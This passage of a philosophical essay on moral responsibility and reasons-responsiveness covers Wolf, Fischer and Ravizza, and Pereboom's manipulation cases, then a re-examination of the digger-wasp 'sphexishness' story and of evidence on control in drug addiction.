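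In practice the two accounts are close. To decide whether the absence of children helped to cause Frank's shot, we would ask what he would have done if children had been there and he had known about them, and Fischer and Ravizza would ask the same question. An experimenter using either theory would have to introduce the missing reason and observe how the agent responds.

### The ability to act for the right reasons

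A person can respond faithfully to her own beliefs and desires even when these no longer fit the world. Someone who is certain that her neighbours are spies may revise her plans intelligently each time she thinks she has found another microphone. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf held that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. In their review of the book, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) describe how she began with cases such as hypnosis, kleptomania and action under duress, and asked what the people in them lack.

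In an earlier paper, Wolf imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. No urge overpowers him, and he is exactly the man he wants to be. Wolf argued that JoJo isn't responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his values. Yet he could easily pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. He may recognise and mostly act on plenty of reasons, including a few moral ones, such as a duty of loyalty to his father. Like Tony, he is blind to the reasons that matter, but his blindness covers most of morality.

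Wolf's requirement treats good and bad actions differently. A woman who dives into a river because she sees that she must save a child can deserve praise even if she could not have stayed on the bank, since she was able to do the right thing. A man who walks away deserves blame only if he could have dived in. Frankfurt's Jones casts doubt on the claim about blame, because he seems guilty even though Black would have prevented him from sparing his victim. Wolf could answer, as Vihvelin and Smith do, that Black leaves Jones's ability to do the right thing intact.

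A more serious worry is that we observe only that JoJo doesn't see the wrong in what he does, not that he *cannot*. Some people who grow up among cruel prejudices come to reject them without much outside help. If we excuse anyone who believes sincerely enough in the wrong he does, we will excuse fanatics and blame people who do the same wrong with doubts. But where the inability is real, Wolf's view seems right, for the same reason that it seems wrong to blame Tony for ignoring a consideration he could not have recognised.

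### Owning a mechanism

Somebody else might have implanted a person's moderately responsive mechanism. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza discuss Judith, who has always hated violence. Scientists secretly implant in her an extremely strong urge to hit a friend, and she does. She would have resisted if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so there is at least one reason she would have acted on. Michael Bratman thought she is to blame, since she could have resisted, but Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe.

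They can excuse Judith because guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's *own*. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, and Fischer quotes three conditions for doing so. She must see that her choices and actions have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment because of how she exercises this agency. Both beliefs must be based appropriately on her evidence. Children usually acquire these beliefs during their moral education. Judith has not yet taken responsibility for the urge, though she might do so later. Fred's phobia, by contrast, developed over time, and Fischer and Ravizza think it plausible to call the mechanism his.

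The requirement to see oneself as a fair target has an odd result. Mele describes Phil, who becomes convinced after long reflection that nobody is ever truly responsible, but goes on caring about other people's welfare and acting accordingly. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Phil is no longer responsible for what he does, so someone could escape responsibility by accepting a philosophical argument against it. Fischer said in 2006 he would consider dropping this requirement and keeping the other two.

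### Sensitivity that others have installed

Derk Pereboom turned cases like Judith's into an argument against compatibilism in general. He describes four ways in which a man called Plum might come to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and have not interfered since.
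3. Strict training at home and in his community made him reason selfishly.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and reasons selfishly because of ordinary causes.

In all four cases Plum would respond to different reasons if he had them. He approves of the desire he acts on, and that desire is not irresistible. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that the difference between each case and the next is irrelevant to responsibility. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else whose actions have deterministic causes.

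According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 but is responsible in Case 2, because he owns the way he reasons only in Case 2. The manipulation in Case 1 is direct and immediate, whereas in Case 2 it stops at the beginning of Plum's life, and he has had years to take responsibility for his reasoning. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but the neuroscientists could also have programmed the infant Plum to take responsibility. He would then own his selfish reasoning because they had arranged it, and it is not clear why that should reassure anyone worried about the reasoning itself.

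McKenna accepts, for the sake of argument, that the cases do not differ in any relevant way, and reasons backwards from Case 4. People who have not already rejected compatibilism should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. If the cases are alike, these people should be just as undecided about Case 1. The more carefully we describe Case 1, so that Plum weighs his reasons and would spare White if he saw a good enough one, the less he resembles a puppet.

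Most people's reaction to Case 1 is nevertheless much firmer than their doubts about Case 4, and Pereboom can fairly ask why the weaker judgement should prevail over the stronger. Part of the answer may be that it is hard to imagine a man responding to reasons as freely as anyone else while neuroscientists control his brain. If they would step in to keep his reasoning selfish when White begged for mercy, he isn't responsive to reasons, but if they would let her plea change his mind, their control is looser than the description first suggests.

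Pereboom concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame. He can still accept that Plum's reasoning controls what Plum does and that the hand-washer's reasoning doesn't control her washing. Even a court that had given up the idea of desert would want to know which of the two would stop for a good reason.

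## The digger wasp, what was observed and what was inferred

The female digger wasp, of the genus *Sphex*, is the animal philosophers most often cite for failing to stop. She digs her own burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it back as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside briefly, then comes out and drags it in. In 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went down alone again. He did this forty times to the same wasp, and she went down alone every time.

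In the famous version of the story, any digger wasp would repeat the routine forever, which supposedly shows that its apparently careful mothering is mindless and mechanical. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found that many of the wasps stopped.

### What the experimenters saw

Fabre's results were mixed. The other wasps he tested in the same colony were as persistent as the first. In a second colony, the trick worked two or three times on the first wasp, and then she seized her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, Fabre fooled the wasp every time. He concluded that the persistent wasps were the majority, but did not say why. The conclusion suited his rejection of evolution and his belief that God had created each species along with its behaviour.

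Several later observers repeated the test. The Americans George and Elizabeth Peckham admired Fabre but had found that solitary wasps varied in almost everything they did. Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner worked mainly on a related genus, *Ammophila*, which hunts caterpillars. W. A. and L. Ribi studied an Australian *Sphex*, and Jane Brockmann spent five years on an American one. The table gives the results as Keijzer reports them. A wasp "broke out" if she took the prey in without visiting the burrow again first.

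| Experimenter | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times; wasps in another colony broke out after two or three trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on three days, broke out after four, four and seven |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before breaking out |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
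| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | One wasp, 15 repeats, after which she grabbed the prey before he could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" repeats before breaking out |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit after all 15 displacements, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She used sixteen positions around the entrance, in four directions and at four distances of up to eight centimetres. She put the prey in fifteen of them in random order, and last in the sixteenth, where the wasp herself had left it. From there the wasp always pulled it in. So the twelve wasps that seemed stuck repeated the visit when the prey was not where they had left it and stopped when it was.

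These wasps were also flexible about means. On every trial they found the prey in a new place and brought it back, which a wind-up toy could not do. If rigidity about means is what counts against agency, they were agents even at their most repetitive. But having just been inside the burrow made no difference to what they did next. Nobody knows how long they would have continued. Baerends saw as many as twenty repeats before a wasp broke out of the routine, so some of Brockmann's twelve wasps might have done so at the sixteenth or eighteenth displacement.

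However, breaking out doesn't prove that a wasp has noticed anything. Suppose each wasp had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit every time she brought the prey back. Her chance of lasting through fifteen displacements would be 0.96¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Of the 22 wasps in Brockmann's test that either lasted to the end or broke out, 12 (55 per cent) lasted. A small random element would therefore explain the totals as well as insight would.

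The wasps also showed little sign of learning from one test to the next. The Peckhams' wasp took longer to break out on the last day than on the first. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out, a result similar to the first round.

The behaviour of one of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain by chance. She was nesting on a steep, sandy slope, where caterpillars slide down without an experimenter moving them. Six times she dragged her caterpillar up to the hole and turned round, but it slid away before she could catch it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. Skipping a step now and then would not produce this behaviour. But this was a single wasp, and most of the others tested did nothing so inventive.

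### How half the record disappeared

For some decades, writers on animal behaviour presented both Fabre's case for fixed instinct and the Peckhams' case for variability. In *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular survey of biology, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty trials and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each of which starts the next. But they ended the same paragraph with the Peckhams' wasp, which they called "not quite so automatic" because she eventually dragged her prey straight in.

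Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He listed *The Science of Life* among his references for the chapter, and his account follows it so closely that it was very probably his source. He left out the Peckhams, and he did not name Fabre, so his readers, few of whom knew much about insects, could not easily look up the experiment. He also changed the wasp "never thought" of pulling the cricket straight in, which describes one animal in one experiment, to she "never thinks" of it, which sounds like a fact about the species.

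Wooldridge thought a computer scientist would recognise the behaviour, because it resembled stored subroutines that certain inputs call up. Dennett quoted his account in 1973 and went on using the story for thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word *sphexish* for this kind of mindless repetition. Many philosophers then repeated it as established fact, including Carruthers in his paper arguing that bees have minds. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels acknowledged doubts about the wasp in a 2007 footnote, but kept her as an illustration because the general idea was clear enough. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, introduces Fabre's experiment by calling the behaviour "highly rigid and stereotypic".

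One of Keijzer's two explanations for why the story has survived is that people with opposite views of the mind can use it. Fabre could use it to argue that insects have only instinct and humans have something else entirely, while Wooldridge could argue that if a mechanism produces such intelligent-looking behaviour in a wasp, a bigger mechanism might produce ours. Neither had much reason to check whether the wasp behaved that way.

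Keijzer's other explanation is that people lose the impression of watching an agent once they can control what it does. In a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, moving objects that would normally have seemed alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. In the story, the wasp seems to turn into a mechanism once the experimenter can make her repeat herself at will. Keijzer presents this only as a hypothesis, but if it is right, we should distrust our impression that the wasp is a mechanism. A child can bring a shopkeeper to the door as often as he likes by ringing the bell and hiding, but the shopkeeper is still the one who walks there. Fabre changed what the wasp found when she came out and, unlike the neuroscientists who manipulate Pereboom's Plum, did nothing to her brain.

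### What else the wasps respond to

Baerends's experiments on repetition were a small part of a larger study he carried out with his future wife. They found that *Ammophila adriaansei* feeds each larva in three stages over several days and works on other nests in between. The wasp begins the second and third stages by visiting the nest without a caterpillar. They replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could count the caterpillars inside and change their number. What the wasp found on this visit, including the size of the larva and how much food was left, affected how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

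Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested the effect of such visits in another way, by offering paralysed caterpillars to wasps of the species *Ammophila pubescens* at their burrows in Dorset. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar, while just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 accepted it. Similarly, no wasp that was starting to dig a burrow took a caterpillar, but 30 of 33 that had finished digging did.

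Together, this experiment and the Baerendses' study make a good case that inspecting the burrow gives the wasp information. This experiment alone doesn't show that the wasps responded to what they had seen, because entering the burrow might make a wasp start accepting caterpillars whatever was inside. But the Baerendses had changed the contents and found that the wasps' later behaviour changed too. In both studies, the wasp arrives without prey and is deciding whether to fetch any, whereas the wasp that Fabre interrupted had already brought her cricket.

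In a 2025 study, Jeremy Field and colleagues followed *Ammophila* wasps on a Surrey heath. They report in their abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, that a mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests at once. She feeds her offspring in order of age without checking them all again. According to Cosmos, mothers chose the eldest's nest in 81 per cent of cases, and they made more mistakes when they had more nests to choose from or when a death had changed the order. The University of Exeter reports that only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 deliveries, or about 19, ended up in another female's nest.

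The researchers also swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one in some nests, and the mothers waited longer before bringing more food. According to Cosmos, this shows that they remember which offspring started with more, but according to the abstract, they went back and looked. Mothers relied on memory when another look would have exposed the offspring to parasites, and looked again when the risk was lower. Repeated inspection in Fabre's experiment therefore does not by itself show that the wasp could not remember the nest.

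Parasites can also make a nest no longer worth supplying. Rosenheim (2021), in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment*, found that a female *Ammophila dysmica*, which puts one or two caterpillars in each nest, cuts back her investment when she detects parasites. This does not show that she weighs the value of the nest against the effort of hunting, because a closed program could include an instruction to stop when parasites are present. Such a program would still make her behaviour sensitive to whether a result is worth having, at least for the threats it covers.

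Like Fabre, Niko Tinbergen led a wasp into an error by moving something while she was out of sight. *An 'instinct for learning'* describes how he placed a ring of pinecones round her nest and moved them after she had flown off. When she came back, she looked in the wrong place because she searched for her nest in relation to the cones. Yet nobody cites her error as proof that wasps are stupid, because it shows that she had learned where the cones were and was using them to find her way.

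### Why a wasp might go back in

Brockmann considered what might move a wasp's prey in nature and found six ways it could be missing when the wasp came out of the burrow. She thought the habit of putting the prey back and going in again was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

Other writers have suggested other reasons for the visit. Some of Teschner's wasps used it to turn round, since they came out head first to take hold of the caterpillar. Such a wasp could not skip the visit unless it learned to turn at the entrance, and Fabre didn't say whether his wasps turned inside. There may also be an intruder in the burrow. The Encyclopedia of Life notes that *Sphex ichneumoneus* females fight if they meet in a burrow, which could be dangerous for one busy with her prey. *Brood parasites that care* (Field, Savill and Foster,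 2023) reports that *Ammophila pubescens* females sometimes replace the eggs in other females' nests with their own. Intruders are a good reason to check after a long hunting trip, but a weaker one when the wasp has been a few centimetres away for a few seconds.

Brockmann's explanation accounts for this better, because a wasp that has just dragged her prey back may have to line it up again, however many times she has already done so. Even a small risk of jamming could justify the visit. Suppose the visit takes ten seconds, catching another cricket takes an hour, and a jam means losing the cricket. Since an hour contains 360 periods of ten seconds, visiting every time would save time overall if skipping the visit led to a jam more often than once in 360 attempts. On these figures, the fortieth visit is as worthwhile as the first, because the earlier visits have done nothing to stop the cricket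 jamming now.

A pharmacist who counts out tablets and starts again whenever someone interrupts her is following a policy of this kind. If a joker interrupts her forty times, she may count the same tablets forty times, and it would be unfair to say that she doesn't know what counting is for. But she would notice the joker long before the fortieth time. The wasp gives no sign of noticing that the cricket moves whenever she goes inside. Noticing this would give the wasp a reason to change her policy, because each visit now leads to another trip to fetch the cricket, which it normally doesn't.

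Wasps are unsurprisingly poor at this, since before naturalists studied them, few can have met anything that moved their prey a few inches each time they went below and did nothing else. One of Teschner's wasps did find a solution on a steep slope, where prey repeatedly slips away without human interference. Fabre thought that instincts suit natural conditions perfectly and fail only under artificial ones. His experiment shows a limit on what the wasp can learn, but it doesn't show that her way of bringing in prey is bad.

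Brockmann's explanation also calls for some caution. The Peckhams' wasp skipped the visit three times and got her grasshopper in each time. This doesn't tell us much, because even if prey jammed one time in twenty, three attempts would usually produce no jams. A better test would be to record how often prey gets stuck among the many wasps that break out of the routine. Even if Brockmann is right, natural selection may have responded to the reason for the visit without the wasp doing so, as with the gazelle's leap.

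### From the wasp to ourselves

Both Hofstadter and Dennett were more interested in people than in wasps. Hofstadter wrote that sphexishness seems "totally opposite to what we feel we are all about", particularly when we think about our own consciousness. Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), used the story to express a fear that lies behind much of the debate about free will, that we may be sphexish ourselves in some less obvious way. The fear can be put as an argument:

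1. The wasp is a mechanism, so she is not free.
2. People are also mechanisms, and they differ from the wasp only in degree.
3. So people are not free.

Dennett set out this argument to resist it. He could accept that the wasp isn't free and that people are mechanisms, but he rejected the word "so" in the first premise. On his view, the wasp falls short because of what she fails to detect, not because her behaviour has causes. Something also causes a person to stop and look round when her shopping bag has moved for the third time, but she is unlike the wasp because the cause is that she has noticed the bag moving.

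The wasp in Wooldridge's version is pitiable because she notices so little, not because her behaviour has causes. She misleads us because she is simple enough for us to see both at once, which makes it easy to blame the causes. If we imagine her noticing more and more of what is going on, her behaviour still has causes at every stage, but there is less and less reason to pity her.

In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) argued that an ability must hold up when conditions vary, so we should test for it by varying them. The philosopher J. L. Austin had missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were. Dennett answered that nobody could test this, and that the result would be of no interest if they could. To learn whether Austin could make such putts, we would have him try ten, with small differences in the grass, the wind and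 his mood, and see whether he holed most of them. Brockmann tested her wasps in much this way by moving the prey to fifteen different places. We would learn nothing more by asking whether a particular wasp, with her brain in exactly the same state, could have skipped the ninth visit.

The second premise, that we differ from the wasp only in degree, is less damaging than it sounds. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, discusses Dennett's comparison with mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a parent, so it seems there can't have been a first one, yet our distant ancestors were not mammals. Dennett concluded that many small changes produced undeniable mammals without any sharp line. In the same way, he thought, a whole can be freer than its parts, and free creatures can have descended from unfree ones. Brincker agrees that freedom evolved gradually, but she thinks Dennett's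 account of how it evolved fits badly with his acceptance of determinism.

The comparison with mammals shows that a difference of degree can separate the free from the unfree, but not that we are on the free side. A critic can reply that Dennett has picked out a defect in the wasp that we probably share. We notice the wasp's loop because we can see the experimenter move the cricket. Someone who understood us as well as we understand wasps might find similar loops in our behaviour that we can't see. For example, a man might leave five jobs in ten years, each time because he found his manager impossible, without ever considering that he might be part of the problem.

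The critic is surely right that we have blind spots, but they don't support the original argument. Its first premise assumed that being a mechanism was enough to rule out control, whereas a critic who worries about what we fail to notice has accepted Dennett's point that noticing is what matters. A blind spot also takes away only some of our control. The man with five jobs may be unable to see his part in the quarrels and still understand what he is doing when he chooses his holidays, friends and food.

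People can also tell one another about their blind spots, which nobody can do for a wasp. The man's sister might point out what the five jobs had in common. She needn't be cleverer than he is; she only needs a different point of view. This won't help with a blind spot that all humans share, and Dennett can't prove that there are none. If there are any, we are less free than we suppose in the matters they affect, but it doesn't follow that we are as badly off as the wasp.

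### Mistakes that people could learn from

In *Sphexishness and Capability*, von Bülow (2004) takes sphexishness to be making the same mistake again and again. A man might, for example, agree with everything his sister tells him and still quarrel with his sixth manager. The definition specifies a mistake because repetition is not wrong in itself. Hofstadter described the opposite of sphexishness as a "general sensitivity to patterns" and an ability to break out of loops of all sorts. But breathing is a loop, and we should break out of it only in special circumstances, such as when we are under water.

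Von Bülow distinguishes two kinds of capability, which can be stated as follows:

- *Practical capability.* A creature is practically capable of doing something in a certain type of situation if, in any representative set of such situations, there are at least some in which it would do it.
- *Technical capability.* A creature is technically capable of doing it if representing its situation in some suitable way, even a false one, would make it practically capable.

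In von Bülow's example, Otto loves Anna and wants to phone her and say so, but he fails every time he tries to make himself do it. He is therefore practically incapable of calling her, or very nearly. But he can use a telephone and speak, and if he were convinced that Anna was longing for him to call, he might well dial her number at once, which would make him technically capable of it. Similarly, von Bülow thinks the wasp is technically capable of dragging her cricket straight in, since she regularly drags crickets into burrows, but practically incapable of doing so when someone has moved it.

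He describes the wasp by quoting Wooldridge, but experiments don't support what he says about her practical capability. He sets a low standard for it, saying that someone who makes one or two basketball shots in a hundred would meet it. The Peckhams' wasp took her grasshopper straight in on three of the about eighteen occasions when she found that it had moved, so by his definition she was practically capable of doing so, as were Brockmann's ten wasps.

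However, the evidence better supports his main claim, which is about learning. He holds that simple creatures are sphexish in a boring way because they are technically incapable of learning from their mistakes. On his view, the wasp can't represent her situation in any way that would let her learn that inspecting the burrow gives the experimenter his chance. The Peckhams' wasp, who did no better on the last day than on the first, fits this description fairly well. The claim would be too strong if it meant that wasps can't learn at all, since they learn where their nests are and what is in them. Von Bülow finds people who repeat a mistake more interesting because they are technically capable of learning from it and still don't.

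This distinction helps with the worry about hidden blind spots. If there are patterns that no human could ever learn to see, we are in the wasp's position with respect to them. But the man with five jobs isn't, because he can see the pattern when his sister describes it, and he may even be good at spotting it in his colleagues. So his failure needs a different explanation, and we can reasonably expect him to do better, which we can't expect of a wasp.

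Technical capability doesn't settle how much we can expect of a person. It is easy to have, because someone can have it while being completely wrong about his situation. A man who is terrified of spiders would pick one up if he thought it was made of rubber, so he is technically capable of picking up a spider. This doesn't show that he could do it knowing what it was. Similarly, the fact that Danielle would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to doesn't show that she could choose it. Von Bülow's notion explains why such failures puzzle us, since only the right view of the situation seems to be missing, but it doesn't tell us whether the person is able to take that view.

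Von Bülow suggests that compulsions, phobias and addictions may be extreme cases of human sphexishness. These cases make the puzzle sharper because someone who has relapsed for the tenth time can often say exactly what he did wrong the previous nine times, whereas the wasp shows no sign of knowing that she has already been in the burrow thirty-nine times.

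## Addiction and control over drug use

In February 2022, nearly a hundred people in Buenos Aires took cocaine that contained traces of a much more dangerous drug. Twenty-four died and seventy others went to hospital in critical condition. Three survivors were back in hospital a day after leaving because they had gone home and used the rest of the same cocaine. Unlike the digger wasp, they had every chance to notice what had happened to them. In *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, Burdman assumes that these three were addicted, though nobody has published their details, and asks why they would even *want* that drug again.

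Drug use that is insensitive to danger can still be sensitive to other considerations. People with addictions are often resourceful about getting drugs, so their behaviour is seldom rigid about means, which is the kind of rigidity that counts against agency. The dispute is about whether their drug use responds when the drug isn't worth having, or when there are strong reasons against taking it. Burdman's *Two problems about moral responsibility in the context of addiction* quotes the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which describes people with a substance use disorder as continuing to use "despite significant substance-related problems". This implies that some reasons to stop have failed, but not that every reason would.

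### Cocaine or five dollars

Hart and colleagues (2000), in *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, offered six experienced cocaine smokers, two men and four women, repeated choices between cocaine and a $5 voucher. The participants stayed in hospital for the study. In each session, they sampled that day's dose and voucher, then chose between them five times. The dose was 0, 12, 25 or 50 milligrams, and the voucher was for either money or merchandise. Every dose was paired once with each kind of voucher, so each person had eight sessions and forty choices. Participants chose cocaine more often as the dose went up, and less often when the alternative was money than when it was merchandise.

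The psychologist Carl Hart describes the experiment in his memoir *High Price*, and WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013) reproduces the passage. Participants typically spent between $100 and $500 a week on crack. One of them, a street bookseller who smoked it four or five times a week, turned down a second dose about fifteen minutes after his first and took the five dollars. The dose turned out to be low. According to Tierney's *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*, participants could collect their rewards only when they left the hospital, so the bookseller gave up an immediate high for a small payment later.

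If the drug simply controlled people, they would not be so particular about the size of the dose. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* argues from such results that people use cocaine in pursuit of a goal, since they won't work or pay for it when they expect less of it. In *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012), participants also chose cocaine less often when the alternative took less work to earn.

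But when the dose was fairly high, Hart's participants typically went on choosing crack. Their response to larger payments is less certain. Tierney writes that every participant chose the cash when Hart raised it to $20, while The American Conservative says that almost no participants chose the cocaine. Researchers who worked with Hart on the 2000 experiment have been less optimistic. Foltin, Haney and colleagues (2015), in *Development of translational preclinical models in substance abuse*, offered a game of chance as the alternative and concluded that ongoing cocaine use is difficult to change in the laboratory, in both humans and other primates. Haney (2021) calls smoking cocaine "extraordinarily difficult to disrupt" in people who are not seeking treatment, although the drug modafinil has reduced it.

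Nobody in Hart's experiment was trying to stop. The researchers recruited only people who were not seeking treatment, because they thought it unethical to give cocaine to anyone who wanted to quit. Someone with no wish to quit doesn't need self-control to turn down a weak dose, and if she takes a strong one, she may simply prefer it to five dollars. The experiment is good evidence that her use responds to whether the result is worth having, but it didn't test whether she could carry out a resolution to stop, which is what Ayer asked about the kleptomaniac.

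### Paying for clean tests

Contingency management comes closer to answering that question, because it pays people in treatment for not using. They give urine samples, often several times a week, and earn a reward for each drug-free sample. According to *A Behavioral Economic Characterization of the Impact of the COVID-19 Quarantine*, the value of the reward often rises with each clean test, so people who have abstained longer lose more if they lapse. The article describes the method as highly effective for a wide range of drugs. To earn these rewards, people have to abstain for days at a time in their ordinary lives, not just turn down one pipe on a hospital ward.

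The rewards don't always help. *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, includes a trial in Los Angeles with 202 people who were taking Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. For sixteen weeks they received prize draws for clean samples, cognitive behavioural therapy, both or neither. The average number of consecutive opioid-free samples did not differ significantly between the groups, either at the end of treatment or at the 52-week follow-up. Another trial, with twelve people, compared cheques with vouchers worth up to $100. High-value cheques produced more abstinence than high-value vouchers. Hart's participants were also more willing to give up cocaine for money than for merchandise.

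The Los Angeles trial doesn't show that its participants were unable to respond to rewards. The medication may already have achieved most of what prizes could, or the prizes may have been too small. But the trial is a reason not to assume that offering a payment will always work.

Even when payments work, how they work may limit what we can learn from them about control. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* proposes that a concrete alternative reward gets people to deliberate and helps them keep options other than the drug in mind. Suppose this is right, and that the same people usually take the drug with little deliberation when they come across it at home. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a clean drug test would then show that deliberation responds to reasons, but it would be little evidence about the different mechanism that leads to use at home. On a theory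 about whole agents, the clean test could count as evidence about the person herself, but defenders of the theory would still have to ask whether the reward had revealed an ability she always had or had given her one for as long as the payments lasted.

### People who stop

Gene Heyman, a psychologist who regards addiction as a disorder of choice, drew on national population surveys. These are a better guide to recovery rates than clinic samples, since people who have recovered have less reason to visit a clinic. Holton and Berridge, in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, report his finding that most people get over their addictions by their mid-thirties, often with minimal help. Heyman argued that most of those who remain addicted do so because they have other psychiatric illnesses. Holton and Berridge add that anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up drugs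 when, once caught using, they must pass frequent random tests or lose their jobs.

*A pluralistic account of degrees of control in addiction*, the paper in which Burdman first set out his own theory, describes two ways to reconcile recovery with the view that addictive desires are irresistible. One is to say that people who recover were never truly addicted. This could protect the view from any evidence, since stopping would itself show that a person had not been addicted. The more interesting reply is that irresistible desires become resistible during recovery. A woman who stops at thirty-five, when she has a job and a child, may have been unable to stop at twenty-five.

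Age alone is less likely to explain why the pilots quit, because they do so when their incentives change. But they also have well-paid work to return to, and Burdman cites evidence that people who are unemployed or have unstable housing are significantly less likely to succeed when they try to quit. So the pilots' success doesn't show that everyone with the same craving could do as well.

### Rats with something better to do

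Animal experiments have probably done more than any survey to make addiction look like compulsion. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes one in which rhesus monkeys could choose between cocaine injections and food, and had no other source of food. For eight days they chose cocaine almost exclusively, and they lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight.

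Other researchers have tested whether rats will keep taking cocaine when doing so brings an electric shock. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, separated the response for seeking the drug from the response for taking it, and punished one or the other. They also varied how long the rats had been using cocaine and whether sucrose was available instead. In shock experiments, usually only a minority of animals persist, and many researchers treat this minority as a model of compulsive drug use in people.

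According to *Is sweetened water solution more reinforcing than cocaine*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, studies of how cocaine use becomes compulsive in animals have almost always given them no alternative reward. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* reports that most rats strongly prefer sucrose and other rewards to drugs when given the choice, although a larger drug dose, having to work harder for the sucrose or a delay in receiving it can reverse the preference. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues reported that rats also chose the company of another rat over methamphetamine or heroin, even if they scored high on a measure of addiction. Delaying or punishing the social contact weakened this preference.

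The philosopher Hanna Pickard titled her 2025 book on addiction *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* The question suits these experiments, because a rat that presses a lever for cocaine in an otherwise empty cage has no better option to ignore. But animals don't always choose an alternative when they have one. The monkeys lost weight with food in front of them, and some rats accept shocks to get cocaine. Since so much depends on what else the animal can have, neither the starving monkey nor the sociable rat can represent addiction in general.

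### The dispute between disease and choice

Some defenders of the disease view have made very strong claims. Burdman quotes Nora Volkow, director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, as saying that in addiction the brain can no longer produce "free will", and Carl Elliott as saying that "the addiction holds the leash". Markus Heilig and colleagues defended the brain disease view more cautiously in 2021, accepting that some criticisms had merit but maintaining that addiction has a neurobiological basis.

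For a compatibilist, the neurobiological basis of addiction can't settle whether people with addictions control their drug use, because playing chess has a neurobiological basis too. Holton and Berridge agree that people can't directly control the dopamine system, the brain system most closely involved in addiction. They point out that we have little control over our perceptual system either, yet we can control how we act on what we see. Burdman adds that some diseases leave a person's moral capacities intact, while a young child can lack such capacities without being ill. Whether addiction is a disease is therefore a separate question from how far it impairs control. He also cites a survey of therapists and researchers in which few supported the view that addiction makes people simply unable to abstain.

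Others see drug use as a fairly ordinary choice. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that an addictive desire is just a strong appetite. Pickard emphasises the purposes drugs serve, such as relief from misery. In a 2012 passage that Burdman quotes, she wrote that consumption is "a chosen means to desired ends", and that people can choose differently if those ends become less pressing or they find other ways to achieve them. Elsewhere she allows that addiction may compromise control to some extent.

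Pickard's view helps explain much drug use that looks senseless from outside. A man may know that drinking is ruining his health but also that nothing else lets him sleep. He would learn nothing new from advice about his liver, but help with sleeping might change what he does. The experiments with money and with rats fit this view well, since the drug's appeal in both depended on what else was available.

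Holton and Berridge think relapse is harder for a choice theory to explain. Some choice theorists say that people with addictions keep using to avoid withdrawal, or because they underestimate how bad addiction will be. If so, people who have gone through withdrawal should be the least likely to start again, since withdrawal is behind them and they know better than anyone what addiction is like. In fact they are much more likely to take up drugs than people who never started. Pickard could answer that they also know what the drug did for them, and that the misery it relieved may still be there. But some people relapse while seeing nothing good in the drug, and it is difficult to say what purpose it serves for them.

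### Wanting without liking

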